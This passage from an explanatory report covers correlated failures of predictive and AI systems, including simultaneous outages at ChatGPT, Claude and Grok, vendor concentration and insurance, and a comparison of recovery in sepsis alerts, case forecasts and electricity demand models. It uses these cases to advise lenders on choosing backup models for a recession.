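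The companies identified no common cause. SpaceXAI apologised to its "impacted compute partners", presumably companies that use its computing centre, but didn't name them. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* leaves open whether the failures were a coincidence or came from a shared dependency that outsiders couldn't see.

The outages are not evidence that the three models make similar mistakes. A lender knows immediately when its model is unavailable, and any working model can take over, even one with the same weaknesses.

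Backup plans can also create a shared weakness. If lenders A and C both switch to B's vendor when their own vendors fail, that vendor may suddenly face three times its usual demand. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues report in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) that three foundation model providers account for more than 80% of deployments, so an outage at one could send a lot of work to the other two. They suggest that insurers, for now, exclude losses caused by a model provider's failure, because many customers could claim at once.

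Ticong recommends testing a backup by temporarily removing the main model from a workflow. Staff should be able to finish the same task without requesting new access, rewriting prompts or waiting for an engineer.

### Recovery and the choice of backup

| Case | What the systems shared | Time to recover | What helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis alerts | The whole model | No recovery within five weeks | Staff who turned the alerts off |
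| US case forecasts | Case counts and, mostly, an assumption of stable behaviour | Trouble returned with each wave | Wider intervals |
| French electricity | Data from before 2020 and, mostly, the same core model | Much improved after a month | Daily updates, Italian data and the Saturday model |
| AI outages | Unknown | Under four hours | Repairs, or any service still running |

Recovery was fastest where people could see the problem and check the result quickly. Grid operators learned the actual demand almost immediately, whereas a lender may wait months to find out whether a borrower repays. In the Kalman filter example, five observations removed about five sixths of the error. Five observations take five days if results arrive daily, but over a year if they arrive quarterly. A lending model could therefore stay wrong through most of a recession even if it updated as efficiently as the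 electricity model.

Simpler methods and human judgement helped in some ways but not others. The no-change baseline beat most case forecasts during rapid change because it allowed for more uncertainty, but the simplest electricity model was never the best choice. People weren't clearly better at predicting case numbers, but they noticed that conditions had changed. Nurses reported the flood of alerts, and engineers added information about the lockdown to the electricity model.

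Another model was most useful when it had different information or was likely to err in the opposite direction. For the three lenders, that might mean a model trained on a region where the recession began earlier, or a pessimistic one that treats every applicant as if the local employer had already closed. Either might be a better backup in the first weeks of a recession than a rival vendor's best model, even if it is less accurate in ordinary times.
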